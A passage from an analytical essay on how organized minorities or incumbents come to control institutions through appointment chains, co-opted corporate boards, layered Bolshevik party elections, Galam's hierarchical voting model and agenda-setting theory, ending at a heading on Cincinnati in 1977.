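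According to Baptist Press' *25 years ago, conservative resurgence got its start* (2004), Bill Powell, a conservative who had worked for the denomination, explained its structure to Paul Pressler, a Houston judge. Pressler and Paige Patterson, who ran a Bible college in Dallas, then promoted the strategy of winning the presidency every year for about ten years.

Conservatives had held the presidency before. W. A. Criswell, a famous Dallas pastor, won it twice in the late 1960s, but by his own account he did not understand its power. He let Porter Routh, the head of the denomination's Executive Committee, give him a list of people to appoint. At least in those years, the staff was already using the president's power, which weakens the claim that conservatives spoiled an arrangement in which ordinary Baptists decided.

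Conservative candidates won every Southern Baptist Convention presidential election from 1979 to 1990. The vote shares below come from Baptist Press, the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Denounce ‘Denominational Dictatorship’* and two reports in the evangelical magazine Christianity Today, *Church Politics Lead to a Showdown at the Southern Baptist Convention* and an account of the 1986 meeting.

| Year | Meeting | Conservative winner | Share of the vote |
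|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Houston | Adrian Rogers | 51% |
| 1981 | Los Angeles | Bailey Smith | 60% |
| 1985 | Dallas | Charles Stanley | 55% |
| 1986 | Atlanta | Adrian Rogers | 54.2% |
| 1988 | San Antonio | Jerry Vines | 50.53% |
| 1990 | New Orleans | Morris Chapman | 57% |

The closest result was in 1988, when Vines won by 692 votes out of more than 31,000. Turnout had risen from about 15,000 messengers in 1979 to more than 45,000 in 1985. That year the messengers elected the defeated moderate, Winfred Moore, first vice-president, a post with no power to appoint anyone.

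In 1988 moderates also challenged the appointments at the final vote by offering the messengers a different slate of trustees for 20 boards. The messengers rejected it and approved 140 trustees, most of them conservative, according to Christianity Today's *Conservatives Rule Southern Baptists* (1988).

The institutions changed hands later than the presidency. William Crews became the first conservative to head one when Golden Gate seminary elected him president in 1987, eight years after Rogers's victory. By early 1989 conservatives had a majority on nearly every board. Southwestern, the last institution to change, got its conservative president in 1994. Seminary professors must now teach within the doctrine of inerrancy, which holds that the Bible contains no errors.

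### Capture or majority rule?

Conservatives call these events a resurgence, and moderates call them a takeover. In 1988 critics spoke of a "denominational dictatorship". Daniel Vestal, the moderate who lost in 1989, asked whether the denomination would "disenfranchise and exclude" the many Baptists who would not join what he called a political move, Christianity Today reported. Moderates said the conservatives' talk of the Bible hid a struggle for power. Chapman replied in the same magazine in 1990 that Southern Baptists had sent their agencies the same signal for 12 consecutive years.

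A peace committee set up by the 1985 meeting reported in 1987 that the quarrel was mainly about how to view the Bible. The historian Gregory Wills told Baptist Press that moderates had mobilized all their resources in 1985 and still lost. Neither source is neutral. Wills teaches at Southwestern, one of the seminaries the conservatives won control of, and Baptist Press belongs to the denomination, whose Executive Committee fired the news service's two senior editors in 1990. Moderates believed the committee fired them because their coverage had not favored the conservatives enough, and founded a rival news service. Its successor, Baptist News Global, nevertheless agrees that conservatives won by bringing ordinary Baptists to the meetings to vote.

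The evidence fits majority rule better than capture. Moderates were free to campaign, copied the conservatives' methods, and came within 692 votes of winning in 1988. The churches, not the trustees the conservatives had installed, chose the next year's messengers, so the conservatives had to win an open vote every year.

The moderates' stronger complaint is about proportion. Conservatives won between 50 and 60 percent of the vote in these elections and ended up heading every agency. The chain of appointments has no way to give a large minority some of the seats. The voters were also few. Even the record meeting of 1985 drew about 0.3 percent of some 14.5 million members, though the presidents before 1979 had no better mandate. In the early 1990s about 1,900 churches left to form the Cooperative Baptist Fellowship.

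The rule remained in use after the quarrel ended. The Biblical Recorder (2025) reported that President Clint Pressley named that year's Committee on Committees, and Baptist Press' *Committee on Nominations report released* (2026) describes the same sequence of nominations.

### How managers come to choose their own supervisors

A company's principals are its shareholders. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, sets his pay and can dismiss him. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the owners of large American companies no longer controlled them. They asked whether anyone could still assume that those in control would run a firm for its owners, and thought the answer depended on how far the two groups' interests coincided (reprinted in Hofstra Law, 2023).

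Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, had already explained how managers kept control without owning much. At election time, a small shareholder could do nothing, attend the meeting and cast a vote that would hardly count, or sign a proxy, a form handing his vote to a committee that the existing management chose. Managers could therefore "virtually dictate their own successors". The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

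The method works when ownership is scattered. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929 held 0.34 percent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 percent. Means classified 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, with 58 percent of the group's wealth, as under management control. He admitted that many of these classifications were "careful guesses", and he had reasonably reliable information on only about two-thirds of the companies.

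Means also described a fight that the managers lost. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana and had in effect controlled it for years. When he asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. The whole board backed Stewart, who also sought the votes of 16,000 employees who held shares. Rockefeller had to write to the shareholders at his own expense, and in March 1929 he won with 59 percent of all outstanding votes. Means doubted that a man with less money and prestige could have done it. He noted that incumbents can charge the cost of such a fight to the company.

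If managers make up most of the board, shareholders lose their one real check on management. The law professor William O. Douglas (1934) wrote in the Harvard Law Review that the managers "came to be their own supervisors", and he wanted boards that were separate from management. American companies later moved a long way in that direction, at least formally. Stock exchange rules adopted in 2002 required most directors to be independent, meaning that they neither work for the company nor have close ties to it.

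### Co-opted boards

Chief executives usually have a say in which independent directors join the board. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested whether this matters. To measure "what the CEO can get away with", they defined co-option as the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office.

Their data covered 18,196 firm-years (one company in one year) from 1996 to 2010, drawn from the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. On average, 69 percent of directors counted as independent, but 47 percent of all directors had joined under the current chief executive. About a third of the average board was both independent and in place before the chief executive arrived.

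The main test was whether boards dismiss chief executives after bad results. Companies seldom admit to a dismissal, so the researchers counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, which happened in 2.5 percent of firm-years. They then estimated how strongly dismissal responded to the company's stock return over the previous year, compared with the market. A negative estimate means that worse returns make dismissal more likely. The estimate was −1.331 at average co-option and −0.476, nearly two-thirds weaker, at one standard deviation above average, where about eight directors in ten were co-opted. With a wholly co-opted board it was −0.092, so returns had hardly any effect on dismissal.

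The share of independent directors did not significantly affect this response. Co-opted directors were weak supervisors even when they were formally independent, while independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office were stronger ones. Boards with more co-opted directors also paid the chief executive more, without tying his pay more closely to results, and their companies invested more in plant and equipment. The researchers interpreted the extra investment as a sign that these chief executives could pursue projects a stricter board would have stopped.

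Success could also explain this result, since a successful chief executive stays longer, sees more directors join, and earns some patience for one bad year. The result held when Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that the chief executive's years in office could explain, though in one of the two versions it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

They also used the 2002 exchange rules as a natural experiment. Companies without an independent majority had to appoint new directors, who joined under the sitting chief executive. A reform meant to strengthen boards therefore raised co-option for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. The effects in these companies were "by-and-large" consistent with the main results.

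The dismissal regression shows that dismissal depended less on performance when boards were more co-opted, but it does not show that friendly directors kept chief executives in office longer. At ordinary stock returns, more co-option went with more departures before age 60. This may be partly because a board is usually at its most co-opted just before the chief executive leaves. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the later literature, however, cites 2019 work by Chen and colleagues in which co-opted directors made dismissal less likely.

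Later studies disagree mostly about whether this is bad for shareholders. Miah (2025) reports that co-opted boards adopt more takeover defences, so they weaken the threat from outside buyers as well as supervision from within, and that they award higher pay while the company does poorly. *The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that companies with such boards innovate more, because managers who need not fear for their jobs can take on projects that may fail. It also reports that pay and dismissal depended less on performance where there were more co-opted independent directors. This confirms the loss of supervision, but the study argues that shareholders may gain from it.

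### How long it takes to replace a majority

Many boards have staggered terms, so only some of the seats come up each year. This delays anyone who wins the power to appoint. If a fraction *f* of the seats falls vacant every year and he fills all of them with supporters, they hold *n* × *f* of the board after *n* years, and a majority once *n* × *f* is greater than one half.

| Seats that turn over each year | Share filled a year earlier | Years to a majority | Share filled by then |
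|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 33% | 2 | 67% |
| One fifth | 40% | 3 | 60% |
| One tenth | 50% | 6 | 60% |

A group that gains a tenth of the seats each year reaches only a tie in the fifth year. The first row matches an objection in the Alaska Legislature's files to a bill for a corporation with nine directors serving three-year terms. The objection was that only three seats would come up at each annual meeting, so a board could ignore a majority of the shareholders and keep control for two years.

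The calculation assumes that the newcomer starts with no supporters on the board and never misjudges an appointee. If a tenth of the board is replaced each year, and a fifth of the sitting members already agree with him and retire at the same rate as the others, he needs four years instead of six. If nobody on the board supports him at the start and one in five of his own appointees proves unreliable, he needs seven.

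The Southern Baptists' chain of appointments had a further delay. A president elected in June 1979 could not affect the choice of trustees until the 1981 meeting. If conservatives had gained a fifth of the seats each year from then, they would have had a majority in 1983. At a tenth a year, they would have had one in 1986. They had majorities on nearly every board by early 1989, so the actual rate was closer to a tenth, and some boards must have changed more slowly still. The delay also protected the conservatives once they had control. If the moderates had won the presidency in 1988, their first trustees would have arrived in 1990. If they then gained a tenth of the seats each year, they would have had to win every presidential election through 1993 to get a majority in 1995.

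Chief executives work on a similar timescale. In the sample that Coles and colleagues used, the median chief executive had been in office for six years and the median board was 44 percent co-opted. That is very roughly 7 percent of the seats a year, which would give a chief executive a majority in the seventh year.

Staggered terms slow down only someone who has to wait for a vacancy. Lewis could revoke a district's charter and replace all its officers at once, and Stalin's Secretariat could transfer a provincial secretary at any time.

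## How layered elections shut out a minority

The Southern Baptists elected their president in a single vote at the annual meeting, but the Bolsheviks used layered elections, in which members chose delegates, who chose further delegates, who chose the leaders. If the majority at each meeting takes all the seats, the minority's share of delegates shrinks at every level, and it may have no one among the leaders.

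Suppose 45 percent of the members in every district support an opposition. The majority at each district conference elects only its own supporters as delegates to the provincial conference, so the opposition has no delegates there. If the opposition's supporters instead all live in 45 percent of the districts, they win 45 percent of the provincial delegates, but the provincial majority then elects no opposition delegates to the next level.

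### Moscow, December 1923 to January 1924

On 5 December 1923 the party leadership adopted a resolution promising more democracy and new people in the party's offices. The Left Opposition, a loose alliance of Trotsky's supporters and signatories of the Declaration of the 46, saw a chance to win delegates. Reznik, in *The Left Opposition and the practices of parliamentarianism within the Bolshevik Party*, followed the campaign through transcripts and minutes in the Moscow archives. Party cells elected delegates to the city's district conferences in mid-December. The district conferences met in early January and chose delegates to the Moscow provincial conference of 10 January. The provincial conference then chose some of the delegates to the national conference that opened on 16 January.

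Preobrazhensky, one of the Opposition's main speakers, complained about the results while the district conferences were still meeting. The Central Committee's supporters had won by 260 votes to 230 in Zamoskvoretsky and by 127 to 90 in Rogozhsko-Simonovsky, yet the Opposition had got only four delegates to the provincial conference. In Krasnopresnensky it had 188 votes but no delegates.

Timofei Sapronov, another Opposition leader, said that the Opposition got three or four of Zamoskvoretsky's 40 delegates and none of Rogozhsko-Simonovsky's. This agrees with Preobrazhensky's account if the four delegates he mentioned were the total for both districts, which his wording allows. If Zamoskvoretsky had divided its 40 seats in proportion to the vote, the Opposition would have had 19.

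The vote counts are in dispute. The Trotskyist writer Tony Cliff, in *The campaign against Trotsky*, gives figures for five districts, and some differ from those in Reznik's sources.

| District | Central Committee–Opposition, as Reznik reports | Central Committee–Opposition, as Cliff reports | Opposition delegates to the province |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamoskvoretsky | 260–230 | 327–205 | 3 or 4 of 40 |
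| Rogozhsko-Simonovsky | 127–90 | 121–90 | None, or at most 4 |
| Krasnopresnensky | Opposition 188 | 605–188 | None |
| Khamovniki | An Opposition majority | 178–157 | Not given |
| Baumansky | Not given | 234–178 | Not given |

The two counts give Zamoskvoretsky totals of 490 and 532, so they may come from different votes. On Cliff's figures, dividing the 40 seats proportionally would still have given the Opposition 15.

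Khamovniki is harder to explain because the sources disagree about who won, and the Moscow party committee's own figures don't settle it. One of its counts covered 277 delegates from the cells, of whom 141 supported the Central Committee and 103 the Opposition, with most of the rest wavering. In another, the Central Committee had nearly twice as many as the Opposition. In the first count, the Opposition was strong among university delegates, with 47 to the Central Committee's 51, and in the army cells, with 37 to 35, but it had only 15 to 44 among delegates from workers' cells.

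Sapronov told the national conference that the Opposition had won 36 percent of the delegates at district conferences in Moscow province but only 18 percent at the provincial conference. Cliff's five city votes also total 36 percent for the Opposition (818 of 2,283). Preobrazhensky gave similar proportions in his speech in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Moscow Provincial Conference January 10-11 1924*, a third of those elected in the districts and over a fifth of the provincial delegates. At the national conference, the Opposition had three of the 128 voting delegates, or about 2 percent, according to *Party Congresses and Conferences*.

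The way Moscow chose its delegates explains only part of the last drop, since the 128 delegates came from the whole country and the Opposition was weaker elsewhere. At meetings in Petrograd that December, 1,132 of the 21,167 members who took part voted for it, about 5 percent. Cliff names nine provincial organizations that the Opposition captured, among them Kiev and Odessa, but Reznik finds that it won a majority in virtually no elected body. It may have carried resolutions at large meetings in these places without winning the conferences that chose the delegates. In Kaluga, for example, a city-wide meeting backed it on 7 January. A special commission later transferred some of the Opposition's supporters in Kaluga and expelled others.

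The provincial conference in Moscow also elected a new Moscow Committee. The Opposition could not put up its own candidates, but it forced votes on removing ten of the majority's, including Kaganovich and Nikolai Bukharin, the editor of Pravda. The count was the same each time, so the conference stopped voting on individuals. When members vote in two solid camps, the larger camp wins every seat, even if each seat is voted on separately.

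Sapronov used the fall from 36 to 18 percent to argue that the Opposition had actually had a majority in Moscow province. If it had lost half its share in a single step, he asked, how many votes had it lost to pressure from officials lower down, in the workers' cells? The fall doesn't support his conclusion, because winner-take-all voting favors whichever side is ahead. If the Opposition had led in most cells, it should have gained delegates at that level. Sapronov needed separate evidence of pressure in the cells, and there is some. Cliff quotes Bukharin's admission that district committees usually appointed the cell secretaries and that a chairman would then just ask whether anyone was opposed. One worker claimed that the Moscow Committee had twice cancelled an election in his factory's cell. This evidence makes it likely that the Opposition's support was above 36 percent, but not that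 it had a majority. Preobrazhensky himself estimated its support in the city at about half.

In *Thirteenth Conference of the R.C.P.(B)*, Stalin (1924) dismissed the idea that officials ran the party against its members. He said that members elected 90 percent of the apparatus and that it was wrong to call the provincial committees appointed. But the complaint was largely about the committees' secretaries, many of whom Moscow had placed. Even if every committee and secretary had won a proper election, a minority of more than a third could still have ended up with almost no delegates.

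Bukharin was more candid in private. Shortly after the victory he asked Zinoviev not to overestimate it. The majority had fought "essentially only in Moscow", he wrote, with "the entire apparatus in our hands", as well as the press and the appeal of party unity, yet the Opposition had proved considerable there. This is good evidence, because Bukharin was on the winning side and had no reason to flatter the losers. In another article, Reznik argues that Pravda succeeded in making even the Opposition's support in Moscow look insignificant to the public.

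The national conference condemned the Opposition as a "petty-bourgeois deviation", with three votes against. The Congress, not the conference, elected the leadership. By the time it met in May 1924, the Opposition had no voting delegates, and Trotsky and Preobrazhensky attended without a vote.

*Projecting Bolshevik Unity, Ritualizing Party Debate* (Takiguchi 2012) describes how the northern province of Arkhangelsk chose its three voting delegates to that Congress. The officials running the provincial conference proposed three candidates, and someone in the hall proposed a fourth. Each official candidate got more than 100 votes. The fourth got ten, with 87 against and 12 abstentions. A proportional rule would not have helped the minority here, since about 9 percent of the vote is too little to win one of three seats. The rule made a great difference in Moscow, where the minority was much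 larger and had more seats to contest.

### Proportional representation, and what the Opposition did when it won

Pravda reported during the campaign that the Opposition's minimum demand was proportional representation on the Moscow Committee. Preobrazhensky said the paper's source had misinterpreted him. Alexei Rykov, a Politburo member who sided with the majority, said the demand would mean a coalition of two parties in every Soviet body, and therefore a split.

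The Opposition never agreed on whether to ask for proportional representation. At the provincial conference, when defeat was certain, a delegate named Nazarov asked the majority to take account of the proportions of opinion shown in the discussion. "Do not ostracize the Opposition, but draw it into the apparatus", he said. Karl Radek, a Central Committee member who supported Trotsky, told another conference that the Opposition was not asking for proportionality.

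The most careful statement came from the minority at Zamoskvoretsky, who accepted that executive bodies should consist of like-minded people so that they could carry out the majority's line, but wanted members to be able to express every shade of opinion in the party. On this view a majority could fairly take every seat on a committee, which has to act, but not every seat in a delegation to a conference, which is supposed to find out what the members think. In a layered election the conference also elects the next level, so a majority that fills the whole delegation has decided the next vote as well.

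Sapronov called the district results "schismatic arithmetic". When somebody shouted that the delegation was proportional, he replied that a minority needed enough delegates to put its whole case. He added that 80 percent of the party would soon not be enough to give the Opposition a majority, and that it would need 95 percent. He was being ironic, but a rule that gives ties to the incumbents can produce a similar result.

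The Opposition did the same when it had the majority. At the district conference in Voskresensk, in Moscow province, its supporters kept the Central Committee's supporters, who were in the minority, out of the delegation to the provincial conference. Pravda reported this on 11 January under the title "What They Promise and What They Give" and said that Sapronov had led the Opposition's supporters there. Pravda was campaigning against the Opposition, and Reznik allows that the article may have left out some circumstances. Even so, the case weakens the Opposition's claim that the results in other districts were simply the work of the apparatus. The rule favored whichever side was ahead, and in far more places that was the Central Committee's side.

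### Leningrad against everyone else, 1925

Zinoviev had defended this way of choosing delegates when it worked for him. He led the Petrograd organization and was holding a provincial conference there on 1 December 1923, before the leadership had issued its resolution on democracy. He told the conference that critics might call it a mockery of democracy for the Central Committee to pick its own delegates just before a congress that would judge the committee. But he said the revolution needed this so that only "the real Party guard" would win seats.

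Two years later Zinoviev was in the minority himself. He and Kamenev had fallen out with Stalin, partly over policy towards the peasants and partly over who should lead the party. The dispute came into the open at the Fourteenth Congress in December 1925, where the 62 delegates from Leningrad (formerly Petrograd) backed Zinoviev as a bloc. They made up about 9 percent of the 665 voting delegates. A few prominent people from elsewhere, such as Lenin's widow Nadezhda Krupskaya, took his side, but no other delegation did, and the majority easily defeated the new opposition.

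Kliment Voroshilov, the commissar for war, joked that the opposition "is built up on the territorial principle", according to the party's report of the debate, *Discussion at the 14th Party Congress* (International Press Correspondence, 1926). It would be odd if almost everyone in one city held one view of the peasantry and almost everyone elsewhere held the opposite. Leningrad certainly had members who disagreed with Zinoviev. Bukharin complained that its organization had refused to send Komarov, a veteran Leningrad official, to the congress because he was loyal to the Central Committee. Another speaker read out resolutions from large Leningrad cells that opposed the city's leaders. Grigory Evdokimov, a Leningrad delegate, insisted that the delegation represented its organization.

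The same practice would have hidden any minority that sympathized with Zinoviev in the other provinces, though there is less evidence that one existed. When Kamenev said that the party should have held an open discussion before the Congress, a heckler called out, "Then you would have lost even the present minority!" The heckler may have been right, since Zinoviev probably owed many of his 62 delegates to his control of the Leningrad organization, just as the majority owed many of its own to friendly provincial secretaries.

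Zinoviev seems to have understood that his delegation depended on the leadership in Leningrad. According to Rykov, he had offered just before the Congress to accept all of Stalin's theses for a common resolution if that leadership stayed in place. The majority refused. Zinoviev kept his Politburo seat for the time being, but he lost control of Leningrad and with it the only delegation he could count on.

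### How few supporters can control the top

Layers can also let a minority win if its supporters are in the right places. Suppose 27 members are split into nine groups of three. Each group elects one representative, the nine representatives form three groups that elect one person each, and those three elect the leader. Two votes win any group, so a faction needs two of the final three people, two of the three representatives who elected each of them, and two of the three members who elected each of those representatives. That is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members, or about 30 percent, and they can choose the leader even if the other 19 all vote the other way.

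In larger groups a bare majority is closer to half. For groups with an odd number of members *n*, the smallest winning share is (*n* + 1)/(2*n*) at each level and ((*n* + 1)/(2*n*))^*k* across *k* levels. As the groups grow, this approaches (1/2)^*k*, so well-placed supporters who make up just over that share of the membership can control the top.

| Levels of voting | Groups of 3 | Groups of 9 | Very large groups: just over |
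|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 17% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 6.25% |

The Bolshevik Rules had about four such steps between an ordinary member and the Central Committee, so in principle a little over 6 percent of the members could have chosen the committee against the wishes of the other 94 percent.

No real faction is likely to reach this limit. It requires units of equal size, a majority that takes every seat at every level, and supporters distributed almost perfectly, with a bare majority in just over half the units and nobody anywhere else. A faction whose members gather where they please will waste most of their votes. The Left Opposition wasted votes this way in the Moscow universities, as did Zinoviev in Leningrad, where his supporters filled every seat in one delegation but had no influence in the Congress.

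An office that can transfer people can more easily avoid this waste. Marxists Internet Archive's *The Thirteenth Party Conference January 16-18 1924*, whose editors sympathize with the Opposition, says that the majority moved Opposition supporters to less important provinces or to places where the majority's support was strong. Moving a few hundred active people out of Moscow could have changed several close district votes. But there is no sign that anyone in the Secretariat worked out where each vote would count most.

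### Galam's model

The French physicist Serge Galam studied what happens to a majority when nobody arranges the groups. *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations* (Galam, 2005) uses a simple model of two parties, the incumbents and the opposition. The model puts the members at the bottom into random groups, each of which elects one representative by majority vote. The representatives then form new random groups and vote in the same way, and so on up to a president.

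Groups of three cannot tie, and both sides face the same threshold of one half. An opposition with 45 percent of the members has no representatives left after eight levels, while one with 55 percent holds every seat. In groups of four, a vote can split two against two. Galam counts these ties as wins for the incumbents, reasoning that most organizations need a majority to change anything. He mentions two ordinary sources of such an edge, an extra vote for the committee's president and the president's right to name some of its members.

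The opposition then wins a group only if it has four of its members or three. If *p* is its share at one level, its expected share at the next level is

*p*′ = *p*⁴ + 4*p*³(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all four members support the opposition. The second is the chance that exactly three do, and it includes a factor of 4 because any one of the four could be the member who doesn't.

An opposition with 70 percent of the members holds all four places in 24 percent of the groups of four and three places in 41 percent, so it wins 65 percent of the groups. Its share falls to 57 percent at the second level, then drops below a majority to 42 percent at the third, 20 percent at the fourth and 3 percent at the fifth. After that it is practically zero.

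The threshold is the share that stays the same from one level to the next, so that *p*′ = *p*. Apart from 0 and 1, the only such share is (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. Opposition support below 77 percent shrinks at every level, and support above it grows. Given enough levels, the incumbents therefore need a little more than 23 percent at the bottom to keep the presidency. For groups of six the opposition's threshold is 65 percent, and it falls towards one half as the groups get larger and ties become rarer.

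Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, also reports a simulation with 16,384 members, groups of four and eight levels, including the members at the bottom. An opposition with 68.62 percent of the members had no representatives four levels up. The representatives on the two levels just below the president all belonged to his own party, so he would have seen no reason to change his policy. An opposition with 76.07 percent still lost the presidency, and one with 77.05 percent won it.

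The model's most important assumption is that groups form at random. *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting* (2013), a later account of the model, also assumes random groups at every level. A real party groups people by workplace and town, where members tend to share opinions. If every group of four were entirely on one side, an opposition with 70 percent of the members would win 70 percent of the representatives. Such clustering gave the Left Opposition its votes in the universities and army cells, and it explains how Leningrad could send 62 delegates who agreed with one another.

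Group size also matters. Ties almost never happen at a district conference with about 500 voters, so Galam's rule for ties can't explain the result in Zamoskvoretsky. The Opposition lost there because it was slightly short of half and the majority kept nearly all the seats. The party's closest equivalent to Galam's bonus for incumbents was the cell meeting, where people afraid to speak counted as supporters of the official candidate.

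Voters in Galam's model also never change their minds or feel afraid. Each group in the model sends one representative, whereas a Moscow district sent dozens and could give the minority a few places. When there are only a few levels of voting, a minority can also win by chance. With groups of three and three levels, a party with 40 percent of the members wins the presidency about one time in five.

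Galam's formula can be roughly compared with the results in Moscow, where the Opposition had 36 percent at the district conferences. For groups of four, the formula gives 14 percent at the next level and 1 percent at the one after that. The actual figures were 18 percent and 2 percent. The formula comes close mostly by luck, since the conferences were not groups of four and the last figure covers the whole country. The model is better at showing that a few rounds of voting are enough to remove a large minority, even if nobody cheats or plans it.

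Adding a third party can reverse the usual advantage of size. Galam considered two large parties that dislike each other and a small one that either would accept as a compromise. When a group of three has one member from each party, the small party wins. If neither large party has half the members, and there are enough levels, the small party eventually takes full control.

Galam suggested that the threshold might help explain the collapse of the communist parties of Eastern Europe. In his model, discontent can grow for years without changing anyone near the top, and then a shift of less than one percentage point removes the leadership at once. The comparison is loose, because those parties also had the support of police forces and a foreign army. Leaders can also learn about opposition without counting delegates, as Bukharin's private remark to Zinoviev shows.

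## Agendas, rules and thinly attended meetings

Whoever decides what delegates vote on, and in what order, has agenda control. This can lead to a decision far from what most of them want, even if they vote freely and the votes are counted honestly.

### One proposal, yes or no

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the simplest case. Only one person or committee, the setter, may make a proposal, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, the status quo continues.

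Suppose the possible decisions, such as budget sizes, lie on a line from 0 to 100. Each voter has a favorite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The median voter, who has as many voters above her as below, wants 50. The status quo is 20 and the agenda setter wants 90. Both 20 and 80 are 30 points from 50, so the median voter will accept anything between them. Everyone who wants more than 50 also prefers 80 to 20, so the setter can pass about 80. If the status quo were 45, he could pass only about 55.

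| Status quo | Highest proposal that can pass | What a setter who wants 90 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 60 | Nothing above 60 | 60, by proposing nothing |

The setter does best when a rejection would hurt the voters most. Voters can therefore be better off if officials may spend some money without asking them, because this raises the status quo. On the line above, raising it from 20 to 45 lowers the result from 80 to 55, much closer to what the median voter wants.

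Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model on school districts in Oregon, which could spend up to a fixed sum without a vote. The sum depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so it varied widely for reasons outside the current school board's control. If the model is right, voters should approve bigger budgets where the sum is low.

In the model, everyone votes and the setter knows what the voters want. Voters who are unsure what a proposal means may do even worse. Lupia (1992) found conditions under which any such uncertainty leaves them choosing between the status quo and the setter's favorite option.

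The right to amend is a much better protection. If a member can propose 50 from the floor, 50 beats both 20 and 80. The setter therefore has an advantage only while his text is the only one on offer, whether a committee secretary or an AI system drafted it.

### The order of votes

Most decisions involve more than one question, such as how much to spend, on what, and who will be in charge. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that majority preferences on such decisions are almost always circular. For example, one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. A chair who chooses the order of votes can use such a circle to lead a meeting to almost any outcome.

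*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with only three voters and four options. The status quo is Z and the chair wants W.

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Z | W | X | Y |
| Ben | X | Y | Z | W |
| Clara | Y | Z | W | X |

The chair puts Y against Z, and Ben and Clara vote for Y. She puts X against Y, and Anna and Ben vote for X. She then puts W against X, and Anna and Clara vote for W. The meeting has adopted W, although all three voters prefer Z to W. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, found that in general a well-designed agenda can reach almost any point, including points that every voter likes less than some other point.

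Voters who look ahead can resist this. If the chair has to announce the whole agenda in advance, Anna, Ben and Clara can work out where each vote leads, and the best the chair can get is X. But Ali and colleagues show that the chair gets W if there are three rounds and she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. In the first round, everyone can see that accepting Y will lead to W and keeping Z will lead to X. Anna prefers W to X, so she votes for Y even though it is the option she likes least.

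This result requires a deadline. Earlier work that Ali and colleagues cite found that having no last round severely limits the chair, because the group can always reconsider. A chair therefore has a reason to invent a deadline.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) also describes practical limits on the power to order votes. The chair has to know everyone's preferences, and voters have to back proposals they like only slightly better than the previous one. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo to the vote last, which rules out any proposal that could not beat it directly. The chair can then do no better than Romer and Rosenthal's setter.

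Feld and colleagues also show that a decision is easy to move towards the middle of the voters' opinions and hard to move away from it. They measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. Suppose the yolk's radius is 1 unit and the current policy is 10 units from its center. One vote can then move the policy less than 2 units farther from the center. If the rules also forbid proposals more than 6 units from the current policy, that limit falls to about 0.6 units.

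A chair who wants an extreme result would need a long series of proposals that swing back and forth, and the members would probably notice. In practice, controlling which proposals reach a vote seems more useful than choosing their order.

### A party with one set of proposals

On 16 March 1921, a year before Stalin became general secretary, the Bolsheviks' Tenth Congress passed a resolution called "On Party Unity". It dissolved all groups within the party that had formed around their own political platforms, with immediate expulsion for anyone who disobeyed. Members could still criticize the leadership, but only before the whole party. In the resolution, which McNeal and Gregor reprint, the congress also promised to consider "businesslike proposals" with the greatest attention.

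The ban on factions brought the party closer to having a single agenda setter. The leadership could prepare a resolution in its own offices, but members in two provinces could hardly draft an alternative together without becoming a faction. The ban was also one-sided in practice, since Reznik describes Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev, who led the Politburo majority in 1923, as a faction themselves.

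Another clause allowed two-thirds of a joint meeting of the Central Committee, its candidate members and the party's Control Commission to demote or expel a member of the Committee, even though the Congress had elected him. Within months Lenin tried to use this clause against Alexander Shliapnikov of the Workers' Opposition and failed by one vote. In October 1927 a joint meeting of the Committee and the Control Commission expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev from the Committee.

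The party Rules of August 1922 changed when members could vote.

| Body | Minimum under the earlier rules | Minimum from August 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| County and provincial conferences | Every three months | Every six months |
| National conference | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Full meeting of the Central Committee | Twice a month | Every two months |

Molotov argued that the new conference schedule merely matched what the party was already doing. That was probably true, so the change itself probably eliminated few meetings. But members could no longer complain after three months that a conference was overdue. A secretary whom Moscow sent to a province just after a conference could now wait six months for the next regular one, enough time to get to know the people who would choose its delegates.

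The Rules let a third of a province's members demand an extraordinary conference outside the regular schedule, but gathering that many would have required the kind of organizing that the 1921 resolution had made dangerous.

### Twenty-six votes out of a thousand

Agenda control is easier to use when few people attend. If 5 percent of a 1,000-member body attends, 26 of the 50 people present can carry a vote. A faction may need far fewer than 26 people. If the other 40 members present oppose a motion 24 to 16, a faction of ten that votes together can pass it 26 to 24.

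Low attendance can also let the setter pass proposals that a full meeting would reject, because the result depends only on the people who vote. In the example with a status quo of 20, the setter could not get 90 from a full meeting whose median voter wants 50, but he could if low attendance moved the median to 55.

Gun owners in the United States, Trotskyists in Britain and opponents of immigration in an American environmental club each tried to use low participation against sitting leaders.

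### Cincinnati, 1977

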